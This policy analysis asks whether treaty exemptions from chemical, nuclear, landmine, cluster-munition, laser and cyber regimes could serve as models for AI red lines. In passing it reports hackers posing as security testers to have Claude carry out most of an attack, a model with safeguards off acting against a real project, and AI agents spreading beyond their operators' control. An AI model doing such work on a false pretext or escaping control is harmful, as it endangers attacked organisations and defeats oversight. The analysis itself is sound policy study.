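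The company's scientists had never seriously considered the question, and decided to test it. They adapted a model that normally helps them avoid toxic molecules to look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted to be even more poisonous. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi (who worked at Spiez) and Sean Ekins described the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022).

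Nobody made any of the molecules, and the list was far from being a weapon. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and many of the candidates may be unstable or very hard to produce. But finding candidates used to require rare expertise, and the OPCW working group cites the experiment as evidence that such models can reduce that need. The group also describes newer AI agents that coordinate design, evaluation and improvement with little human guidance, so the 2022 result seems to understate what is possible now.

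The experiment was almost certainly legal under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its purpose was to warn people about a threat, which counts as either protection or peaceful research, and it did not use or produce any toxic chemicals. It is less clear whether the experiment would be allowed under the Global Call's red line against AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction. The adapted model plainly could have helped a weapons programme, even though its users had no such aim.

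Urbina and colleagues themselves wrote that they had crossed a grey moral boundary, and that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. Their warning was still useful, and they withheld details that would have helped imitators. A strict ban on such work might have left governments less aware of the danger without stopping criminals from discovering it. The case supports an exemption for defensive research, but it shows that researchers can create something dangerous in an afternoon, before anyone has thought about how to guard it.

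### Can these clauses work for model weights?

A trained AI model is stored as its weights, a large set of numbers that determines how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model, and can often remove its safeguards. If a defence laboratory trains a model to propose nerve agents so that it can prepare antidotes, a treaty would have to control the model's weights.

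The chemical and biological weapons conventions both forbid states to *develop* the banned weapons, so a state that uses AI to design a nerve agent for its army is already in breach. Owning the model is different, because the chemical treaty's definition of a weapon covers toxic chemicals, munitions and equipment for using those munitions, but not a file that describes chemicals. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that the treaty rests on the assumption that controlling toxins, facilities and ingredients is enough, while AI moves part of the risk away from physical things.

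Drafters could easily extend the purpose test to AI models, for example by allowing a state to hold a nerve-agent model only for protection against nerve agents. Compliance would be harder to prove than it is for chemicals, where the quantity is evidence of the purpose. A state with 200 tonnes of sarin cannot credibly claim to need it all for work on gas masks. But the same model file may help to design both the poison and its antidote, and a state with aggressive plans needs no more of it than a state without them. Without the quantity limit, the chemical treaty's clause would work much more like the biological one, under which states mostly have to rely on each other's assurances.

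Limiting the number of copies of a model instead would achieve little. A second tonne of nerve agent allows another attack, but a second copy of a model only helps its owner design things faster. A single illegal copy could also be used to make any number of others at almost no cost. Germs can be multiplied in a similar way, but keeping them alive takes nutrients, equipment and trained staff.

Some of the chemical treaty's other conditions would carry over to AI better. The treaty limits types of chemical as well as quantities, so an AI treaty could restrict the most dangerous kinds of model even though it couldn't limit their quantity. The requirement for a single declared facility could become a rule that such models run only at named sites, on computers with no outside connection. Members may also transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, normally after 30 days' notice, and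 the recipient may not pass them on. A similar rule for model weights would be legally clear, and an honest government could follow it.

Checking compliance would be much harder for AI models than for chemical agents. Inspectors can add up how much agent a laboratory made, subtract what it used and compare the result with what is in the store. This method reveals missing agent, but it wouldn't reveal a stolen copy of a model, because copying removes nothing. Logs of who opened a model and what they asked could replace some of this accounting, provided the host state hadn't altered them. The people running a protective programme would also resist handing over their queries, because these reveal which poisons their troops cannot yet survive.

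Someone still has to turn a design into a substance, and the old limits on ingredients, facilities and finished agents apply at that point. This gives a red line against chemical weapons a substantial second barrier if the first one fails. The second barrier may be getting weaker, though. The OPCW working group points out that automated laboratories can let customers order chemical work remotely without handling the ingredients or running the equipment, so monitoring who buys chemicals would reveal only some of the people involved.

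## How have exemptions fared in nuclear, landmine and other arms treaties?

Most exemptions in the rules on nuclear technology, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers have done little harm. Only one, the permission for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, clearly helped a state towards a weapon that other governments were trying to prevent. India used it to justify a nuclear test in 1974. The most serious recent losses of members were from the Mine Ban Treaty, which has almost no exemptions. Five countries on or near Russia's border left it in the winter of 2025–26 because it gave them no lawful way to lay antipersonnel mines, however great the danger.

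### Uranium for submarines

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on the others by accounting for their uranium and plutonium, a system called safeguards. But the NPT requires safeguards only on material in peaceful activities, and it doesn't ban military uses of nuclear energy other than explosives. A country without nuclear weapons may therefore run a submarine on a nuclear reactor.

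Negotiators wrote paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement specifically with submarines in mind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). A country must make an arrangement with the agency before it can exempt a submarine's nuclear fuel from safeguards, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. The country promises not to use the fuel in weapons and keeps the agency informed of how much there is. The agency can negotiate over timing and reporting, but it has no right to approve the military activity or see classified details of it.

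Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, pointed out that inspectors may be unable to check the nuclear material that fuels a country's submarines, even though the ban on nuclear weapons covers all of the country's nuclear material. In theory, a country could withdraw highly enriched uranium from safeguards for its navy and build a bomb with it.

No country has yet used paragraph 14. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped the idea two years later. Australia may be the first. Under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States, it intends to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. In March 2023 it formally asked for talks on an arrangement, according to the IAEA (2024). The talks were still going on in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026) from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations,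 Vienna.

China has led the opposition to the deal. In papers circulated by the IAEA, critics estimate that the submarines will need between about two and four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, and the higher figure would be enough for 160 bombs. These estimates don't show that Australia is likely to build a bomb. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, Australia will receive the fuel in welded power units, and extracting material for a weapon would take chemical processing plants that it does not have and has promised not to seek. The three governments have also agreed not to transfer any fuel before the arrangement with the IAEA is in place.

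The precedent Australia sets is more worrying than Australia itself. The next country to invoke paragraph 14 might be one that enriches its own uranium, and Iran has already announced plans for naval reactors. If Australia gets lenient terms, the IAEA will find it harder to insist on strict ones for Iran.

Brazil is building its own submarine, which will run on low-enriched uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Its safeguards agreement has a different clause, under which "special procedures" govern how safeguards apply while the fuel is in a submarine, Brazil explained in a working paper published by the United Nations. Brazil opened talks on these procedures in December 2021, according to the IAEA (2024). At the 2026 NPT review conference, Brazil described regular consultations on how to protect naval secrets while letting inspectors confirm that nobody had diverted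 the fuel.

The slow pace of both negotiations is a mild safeguard. Neither country can end inspections just by declaring its fuel exempt, so the exemption is not entirely self-judging.

### India's "peaceful" bomb

In the 1960s, engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The Americans carried out 27 such tests and the Soviets more than 100. Article V of the NPT promised to share any benefits with other members, but only the nuclear powers would handle the explosives. Because a device that can excavate a harbour can also destroy a city, the treaty forbids the other members to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices".

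India never joined the NPT, but it had a research reactor that was supplied by Canada and used American heavy water. It had promised both countries that the reactor would serve only peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from this reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept any nuclear explosion as peaceful, but the original agreement did not define "peaceful", and India interpreted the word for itself. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the project, acknowledged in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. India openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

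Governments took more than 20 years to close this gap. Countries that exported nuclear technology began to coordinate stricter controls in 1975, largely because of the Indian test. During talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China wanted to keep the option of peaceful explosions and gave it up only in 1996. The treaty bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", and members could reopen the question only by consensus. It isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, but nobody has openly carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since the Soviet Union's last one in 1988.

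Governments could give up the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions more easily because the explosions had almost no commercial value. American tests did release natural gas, but it was radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. Governments would find it much harder to withdraw an exemption for AI that designs both medicines and poisons, because the medicines would be worth a great deal.

### Mines kept for training

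The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", the same phrase that campaigners use for AI red lines. Article 3 lets members keep some mines to develop and teach ways of finding, clearing and destroying them. It limits these to "the minimum number absolutely necessary" but gives no figure. Many negotiators said they meant hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands.

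Governments started well above that. The Monitor's *Mines Retained for Training and Research (Article 3)* (2020) reports that 88 states initially declared 1,177,703 mines and had since destroyed 87% of them. The Monitor's *Mines Retained* later counted 143,160 retained mines, equal to about a quarter of 1% of the more than 55 million stockpiled mines that members have destroyed. The number of states keeping mines has also fallen, from 76 in Human Rights Watch's *Mines Retained for Training (Article 3)* (2011) to 62 in ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual report by the main campaign groups against landmines and cluster munitions.

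Reporting is the weak point of the training exemption. In 2020, the president of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention found that only 27 of the 66 states then keeping mines had submitted that year's report. Bangladesh and Finland each still held more than 12,000 mines in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute minimum. But stocks of that size would be little use in a war, since 12,000 mines spread along Finland's border with Russia would come to about nine per kilometre. When Finland decided it might want mines for a war, it had to leave the treaty, because the training exemption did not cover that use.

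### Five exits and a suspension

A member can leave the Mine Ban Treaty by giving six months' notice and explaining why. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound by the treaty until the war ends.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. They were also the first from this treaty, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a mine-clearance charity. New members, most recently Lebanon, partly offset these exits, and the treaty now has 162 members.

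The departing governments blamed the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022. But the armed forces of Latvia and Estonia had recently seen no need to leave. ICBL-CMC records that Latvia's army advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and that its commander said far more efficient weapons were available. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. Three months later, both countries' defence ministers recommended withdrawal to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". The armies may have changed their minds as the war went on, but the ministers' wording suggests that they wanted to keep the option of using mines and had no urgent need for them.

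The wartime rule was meant to keep members in the treaty when they are most tempted to use mines, but it probably encouraged nervous members to leave early. A government that thinks it might want mines in a future war has to withdraw while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister, for example, said that the country faced no immediate military threat when he announced his government's plan to withdraw.

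Ukraine was already at war, so it was too late to withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty. In July 2025 it instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. It argued that it had joined in reliance on security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994, and that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from a treaty under general international law. ICBL-CMC replies that the treaty applies in wartime, permits no reservations and does not let a state at war withdraw, so its drafters had events like an invasion in mind. This seems the better reading, and *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Rising, 2026) also reports that the treaty does not allow suspension.

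Ukraine in effect claimed a self-judging exemption that the Mine Ban Treaty does not contain. ICBL-CMC found increasing signs that Ukrainian forces were using antipersonnel mines, including some supplied by the United States, though the scale was unclear. Ukraine had also missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and last reported nearly 3.4 million mines remaining.

### Cluster munitions and American allies

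A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many fail to go off and kill civilians for years afterwards, much as mines do. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans these weapons but contains two important exemptions.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons by defining cluster munitions narrowly. A weapon falls outside the ban if it carries fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, is therefore legal under the convention.

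This definition has worked well. It exempts weapons because they lack the features that made cluster munitions dangerous to civilians, and outsiders can check most of the conditions by examining the design. Manufacturers can't easily relabel an ordinary cluster bomb with hundreds of bomblets as one of these shells.

The other exemption, Article 21, allows members to join military operations with countries outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. American allies wanted it because the United States was not going to join the treaty, and without it a British or Canadian officer on a joint staff might have risked prosecution for an American air strike. The article still bars members from using the weapons themselves, or from requesting their use when they alone choose the munition.

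Members disagree about how much else Article 21 permits. Australian law lets visiting foreign forces keep cluster munitions in the country, but other members think the treaty forbids this. Some of the cluster munitions that the United States sent to Ukraine from 2023 onward reportedly came from an American depot in Germany, which is a member. So Article 21 has weakened the ban on assistance somewhat, but no member has used it to justify firing cluster munitions itself.

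Most NATO countries joined the convention, and they might not have done so without Article 21. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave, because it wanted the option of using cluster munitions in its own defence, which Article 21 does not allow.

### Lasers that blind by accident

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors. The ban expressly does not cover blindness that results incidentally from such uses, but armies must take all feasible precautions against it.

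This ban came unusually early, before any army was known to have used such a weapon on a large scale. The United States cancelled a laser programme around the time of the negotiations. A Chinese company had displayed a portable blinding laser at an arms fair in 1995, but China later joined the protocol, as did the United States and Russia. No state is known to have deployed a weapon in clear violation of the protocol since.

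The narrow definition left armed forces free to develop almost every laser they wanted. Soldiers in Iraq used bright "dazzlers" to warn drivers approaching checkpoints, and the devices accidentally injured some American troops' eyes. The protocol has no inspectors to check what a laser was designed to do. It has probably held because blinding people was repugnant and had limited military value, so few governments had much reason to cheat.

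Similar wording would be risky in an AI treaty. A ban on models "specifically designed" to help with nerve agents would miss a general-purpose model that had learned the same chemistry while being trained for other tasks.

### The case for an escape clause

Barbara Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of 234 agreements in *The Continent of International Law* and argued that states use escape clauses, limited durations and similar provisions to cope with uncertainty. A government that does not know what dangers it will face in ten years is more willing to accept a strict rule if it can relax the rule in an emergency.

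Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) worked out the logic of escape clauses in trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. In a simplified version, a government gains *b* by setting a rule aside during a crisis, loses *c* by using the escape clause, and would lose *v* by forfeiting the whole agreement. If *c* is close to zero, the government will use the clause constantly and the rule will mean little. If *c* is greater than *v*, the government will never use the clause, and in a bad enough crisis it will break the rule or leave. If *c* is between zero and *v*, the government obeys the rule as long as *b* is less than *c*, uses the clause when *b* is greater, and goes back to obeying the rule once the crisis is over.

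In trade, *c* might be compensation to the countries that lose sales. In *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), a book on exceptions in trade law, Krzysztof Pelc emphasises another kind of control, requiring the government to show that its circumstances are exceptional.

The Mine Ban Treaty fits the theory quite well. It has no escape clause for war, and when the danger rose, five members left and a sixth claimed a suspension that the treaty doesn't provide for. The refusal to make exceptions also kept some countries from joining at the start. During the final negotiations in 1997, the United States asked for an exemption for mines in Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States never joined.

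But an exemption for dangerous borders would have greatly weakened the ban, because the countries that most want mines usually have a dangerous border. A more permissive agreement already exists in a 1996 protocol that restricts how armies may use antipersonnel mines but does not ban them. Its members include Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea. Membership did not stop Russia from mining Ukraine on a scale not seen in decades. The stricter treaty has not restrained Russia either, but it led 94 countries to destroy their stockpiles, and 162 still belong to it. On this evidence, the negotiators were right to refuse the Korean exemption.

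The cluster-munitions convention is a more successful example of relaxing a treaty's terms to gain members, since Article 21 kept American allies in without letting them use the weapons. Lithuania's exit shows that an exemption keeps a member only if it covers what that member fears. The major military powers joined the laser protocol because it required very little of them. In the NPT, the submarine clause removed an objection from countries such as Italy, which were considering nuclear ships, and it did no harm for half a century because nobody used it.

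But strict bans don't always lose members when danger rises. No country has left the chemical or biological weapons conventions, although neither allows members to use the banned weapons in self-defence. The theory doesn't account for how useful governments think a weapon is. Few governments now think they need anthrax, whereas mines are cheap, easy to lay and clearly useful for slowing an invasion, even if the Baltic armies once thought other weapons did this better.

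### Which exemptions lasted

The table sorts the cases by outcome.

| Exemption | What limits it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mines for training | The "minimum number" necessary, with no figure | Held, despite poor reporting |
| Cluster weapons outside the definition | Number, weight and design of the submunitions | Held |
| Lasers not designed to blind | The purpose of the design | Held, but had little to resist |
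| Joint operations with non-members | A ban on members' own use | Held in part, with disputes over stockpiles and transit |
| Fuel for naval reactors | An arrangement with the IAEA | Unused so far |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | The stated purpose | Abused by India, later closed |
| No exemption for mines in war | Not applicable | Five members withdrew and Ukraine claimed a suspension |

The exemptions for training mines and permitted cluster weapons have both held, and both set limits that outsiders can count or inspect. India justified its nuclear test by a stated purpose that nobody could verify from the device itself. The laser protocol also relies on purpose and has survived, so a rule based on purpose can work when states have little reason to cheat. Such a rule is less likely to work for AI, because governments may badly want agents that can attack a rival's networks.

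Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these are not a random sample. They come from treaties famous enough to have attracted campaigners and historians, and the five exits from the mine treaty had one main cause, the war in Ukraine. The sample also leaves out talks that collapsed because governments could not agree on an exemption, so exemptions may be more necessary than these cases suggest. They may also be less safe, because secret abuse would go unrecorded. All of these treaties deal with physical objects, which are much harder to copy than AI models.

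## Could a ban on AI cyberweapons bind state cyber operations?

A narrow ban might bind state cyber operations, but the one campaigners have proposed would leave most state hacking alone. It targets the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Militaries and intelligence agencies already want to keep control of their tools, so they could continue most of their current operations. Existing cyber rules do little to constrain states, because they either exempt governments or set limits that nobody can enforce. States are more likely to accept a few narrower bans, without exemptions, on operations that few of them want to carry out.

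### What an intelligence agency could still do

Suppose an intelligence agency sends an AI agent into a foreign electricity company's network. An officer has approved the mission, and the agent stops when she tells it to. It copies plans of the grid and leaves itself a hidden way back in. Two years later the countries are at war, and the agency uses that access to black out a city.

The spying and the hidden access seem to fall outside the proposed ban, because the agency never loses control of the agent and the power stays on. The blackout is harder to place. The FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists three activities that the ban covers "at minimum", and each has a qualifier that could help a government:

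- AI-assisted campaigns to trick people out of their passwords on a large scale, if novices can run them;
- attacks in which AI carries out the full "kill chain", meaning every step from scouting to damage, autonomously and against "hardened" infrastructure;
- the discovery and exploitation of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, if this "systematically outpaces" the defenders' ability to fix them.

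A military lawyer could argue that the attack that caused the blackout was not fully autonomous because an officer approved one of the steps. If the target were a small waterworks with a factory-set password, the lawyer could also argue that it was not "hardened". The drafters presumably chose "hardened" to set a threshold for dangerous AI, since breaking into a badly protected waterworks takes little skill, but such an attack could still harm the people who drink the water.

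The wording on zero-days would trouble an intelligence agency most. An agency that uses AI to find hundreds of flaws and keeps them secret is trying to stay ahead of the people who fix them. But the agency could argue that it has released nothing. The FAQ doesn't explain how careful, secret exploitation can count as "uncontrolled release".

The experts who met in London in December 2025 worried about AI that finds and exploits zero-days faster than anyone can respond, according to The Future Society. But the two cyber red lines in its summary would ban models that can communicate in hidden codes and strictly limit outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure. Neither covers a government that attacks another country's networks.

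### How existing rules treat the state

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American police or intelligence agencies. A manual by the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section describes such activity as "explicitly excluded". The exemption doesn't mention the armed forces, which get their authority for cyber operations from other legislation.

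The clause doesn't protect foreign officials either. In 2020 American prosecutors used the same law to charge Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017. The officers were presumably following orders, as American officers would be in a similar operation. If every country copied this approach, each would exempt its own hackers while prosecuting those of other countries.

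The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty against cybercrime, requires its members to make it a crime to enter a computer system "without right". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this wording does not cover what officials do under lawful government authority, for example to protect national security. Each member decides how to put this into its own law. A government hacker can therefore have a "right" under his own country's law to enter a foreign computer, even if its owner objects.

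The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime uses the same phrase for illegal access and doesn't mention state cyber operations. It needs 40 parties to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. In April 2026, Viet Nam became only the third country to ratify it, according to WVR's *Vietnam submits instrument of Ratification for Hanoi Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* reports 75 signatories.

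Because these laws are aimed at criminals, they can still serve their purpose with the exemptions in place. The same exemptions would be a poor model for an AI red line that is also meant to stop governments from attacking one another.

The United Nations has a norm against such attacks, but it is voluntary. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber activity "contrary to [their] obligations under international law". The General Assembly endorsed the group's norms by consensus. Because the norm covers only cyber activity that breaches international law, it does not rule out attacks that the laws of war permit, perhaps including the blackout in the example.

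The norm also doesn't cover spying or preparing for an attack, since neither damages anything. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is right, China could plausibly say that it had not yet broken the norm.

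### A code for commercial hacking tools

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the trade in commercial hacking tools, such as spyware that takes over a phone. Its code for governments does not ban states from using these tools, and it does not cover tools they build themselves.

The code, published by the Pall Mall Process (2025), is voluntary. Under it, governments should use commercial tools only for lawful purposes, including national security and defence. Decisions to use the tools should follow "nationally determined principles", so each government largely judges itself. The code also cites five of the UN's cyber norms by letter, but not the one against damaging critical infrastructure.

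Still, it includes some recommendations that an AI treaty could borrow. Governments should record who authorised each use of the tools, have their use independently reviewed, and make sure the tools don't leak. An exempt agency could do all of this without revealing its targets to a rival.

On 11 November 2026, fourteen governments endorsed a second set of guidelines, for companies that make and sell offensive cyber tools. The French foreign ministry said the guidelines do not question "uses that states consider legitimate" in national security and defence, as Martin (2026) reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. This is a clear self-judging exemption, because each state decides which uses are legitimate. The guidelines also carry no penalties. Campaigners had asked for mandatory kill switches, but the guidelines do not require them, according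 to Starks (2026) in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*.

The case for this gentle approach is that it brings in important governments. The United States, which rejects international control of AI, signed the November guidelines. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos (*Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, 2026) that drafting the code for states had started new debates inside governments. She doubted that many governments would volunteer to be held to account, because they consider these tools important to their security.

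Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the process anticipates and even encourages more use of spyware. An article in Lawfare urges the organisers of the process to extend it to tools that states develop and to add a way to hold governments to account.

The exemption has also brought in fewer governments than one might expect. Most of the 43 countries represented at the November conference didn't endorse the guidelines, which would have placed almost no limits on their security services. Israel and India, where important sellers of hacking tools are based, had not joined the process when Panagiotopoulos wrote in July. This suggests that a generous security exemption may not be enough to get states to sign an AI treaty.

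### Why cyber is the hardest field

Attack and defence use the same skills. Companies pay testers to break into their networks, and a good tester works much as a criminal does, but with the owner's consent. An AI model can't easily verify that consent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

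A ban on the ability itself, like the one in the 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, would therefore take a useful tool away from defenders. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem because a few declared laboratories can test antidotes with a few grams of nerve agent. Cyber defence requires thousands of companies to have AI that is as good at finding flaws as the attacker's.

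Inspections would also be harder than for chemical weapons. Inspectors can weigh nerve agent without making it less deadly, but a cyberweapon that depends on an unknown flaw may be useless once the target learns about the flaw and fixes it. A government that declared its cyberweapons, as states declare their chemical stocks, could lose many of them. Secrecy is therefore a stronger objection to inspections here than in most other fields.

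Exempt programmes can also arm other people. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within weeks, hackers had used it in WannaCry, a worm that the US and UK governments blamed on North Korea and that disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England. NotPetya used EternalBlue a month later. An official programme can also endanger outsiders when nothing is stolen. In a July 2026 test, a model that the UK AI Security Institute ran with cyber safeguards off acted against a real software project.

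No major power has renounced cyber operations, and British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools, according to Panagiotopoulos. Civilian services are among the targets. Le Diplomate's *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 France blamed Iran for a cyberattack that had disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of supermarket sites a month earlier. Iran disputes this.

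Hackers can do much of their work without AI. Hakmeh (2026) wrote in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that AI has made attacks in Europe easier to launch, but that most still exploit old and familiar weaknesses. A government could sign a strict ban on AI attack agents and still do a good deal of damage with ordinary software, which makes the ban less useful but also easier to accept.

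### Which governments have the best models

Governments say little about how they use AI in their own operations, so the public evidence is patchy, and the best of it comes from the United States. Anthropic's special terms for the Pentagon covered offensive cyber operations, and the NSA reportedly began using the company's Mythos model around April, when only selected organisations had access. A presidential order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

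None of this proves that an American agency has attacked anyone with these models, and the NSA also defends government networks. Even so, companies could comply with a ban on "uncontrolled release" by withholding their most dangerous models from the public while security agencies keep access. The ban would still be worth having against criminals, but it would do little to limit states because it would mostly preserve an arrangement that suits them.

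At a UN meeting on cyber security in July 2026, speakers described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for flaws and speeds up attacks, according to the summary in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that raised this concern. States also complained that the line between government hackers, criminal gangs and activists was blurring. This would weaken any ban that binds only official forces, because a government could obey it and let a friendly gang carry out the attacks.

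States have no obvious venue for negotiating a ban on AI cyberweapons. Participants in the July meeting wanted to avoid duplicating UN talks on AI governance, but the UN's main forum for those talks excludes military AI. The cyber forum's working group on new threats to critical infrastructure, led by Australia and Egypt, seems the most natural place to start.

### Bans that might need no exemption

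Rival states have agreed to a narrow limit on cyber operations before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The promise needed no security exemption because it didn't cover political or military spying. The security company FireEye counted far fewer break-ins by China-based groups afterwards, although the decline had begun in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. At best the promise led to a few years of restraint, but it didn't require either government to expose its spies.

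A ban on AI agents that spread beyond their operator's control has the best chance of binding states, because a weapon that may also harm the attacker's own country is not very attractive. In June 2017, for example, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread by itself to companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, which Russia denies, but Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, also reported an attack. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and breaches of a ban would be easier to detect than most secret cyber activity because every victim ends up with a copy of the code.

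States would still argue about what "control" means. Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had an expiry date and sabotaged only equipment that matched its target. But it also copied itself onto tens of thousands of computers outside Iran. It would therefore have violated a ban on uncontrolled spread but not a ban on uncontrolled damage. The United States and Israel, which most experts believe were responsible for Stuxnet, would presumably prefer the weaker ban, on damage.

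The stricter wording is the safer choice for AI cyberweapons. Stuxnet could do only what its programmers had written, whereas an AI agent on someone else's computer may act in ways its developers did not plan. But the centrifuge plant was not connected to the internet, so the operators could not have relied on sending a stop command once Stuxnet was inside. Governments that want to keep the option of attacking isolated networks would probably ask for limits set in advance, such as an expiry date and a list of permitted networks. That seems a reasonable compromise if the agent cannot copy itself outside those networks. An agent that can would also fall under the loss-of-control red lines.

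Most governments would give up very little by accepting a ban on agents aimed at hospitals. The laws of war already protect hospitals, and criminals seeking ransom have carried out most of the worst recent attacks on them. The word "aimed" weakens the ban, because WannaCry disrupted English hospitals without targeting them, and an attack on the power grid can shut down a hospital without touching its computers. The ban would protect patients better if it also required operators to keep their agents out of medical networks and to avoid foreseeable harm to hospitals. Military planners would like that much less, because it could rule out attacks on power grids that supply hospitals.

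A ban on AI cyberweapons could prevent the most harm in nuclear command, but cheating would also be hardest to catch there. The Global Call's nuclear red line forbids states to delegate launch decisions to AI, but it doesn't forbid them to send AI agents into each other's launch systems. A government that found such an agent during a crisis could not be sure whether it was there to spy or to disable the missiles, and might fire them while it still could. Banning only sabotage would not remove that fear, so the ban would have to cover spying as well.

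Intelligence agencies would be very reluctant to give up hacking into rivals' nuclear command systems, since few secrets are more valuable to them than a rival's nuclear plans. Some satellites and radio links also carry both nuclear and ordinary military messages, and an army may want to attack them in a conventional war. States could limit the ban to systems used only for nuclear command, but that would leave the shared satellites exposed. Even so, every nuclear power has its own command system to protect, so all of them would gain something from a promise to leave one another's systems alone.

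## What room do rules on autonomous weapons leave for military use?

Rules on autonomous weapons leave a lot of room for military use. A treaty on these weapons can hardly exempt defence, because armed forces would be the main users of whatever it banned. Governments that want to keep such weapons therefore define the banned kind so narrowly that few real ones qualify, let officials waive the rules, or keep the rules non-binding. On 21 November 2026, after 12 years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding.

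### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons every year since 2014, and in 2017 they assigned the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

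Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach. The first tier bans weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The second allows the rest under conditions, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate.

The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, defines these weapons as any combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

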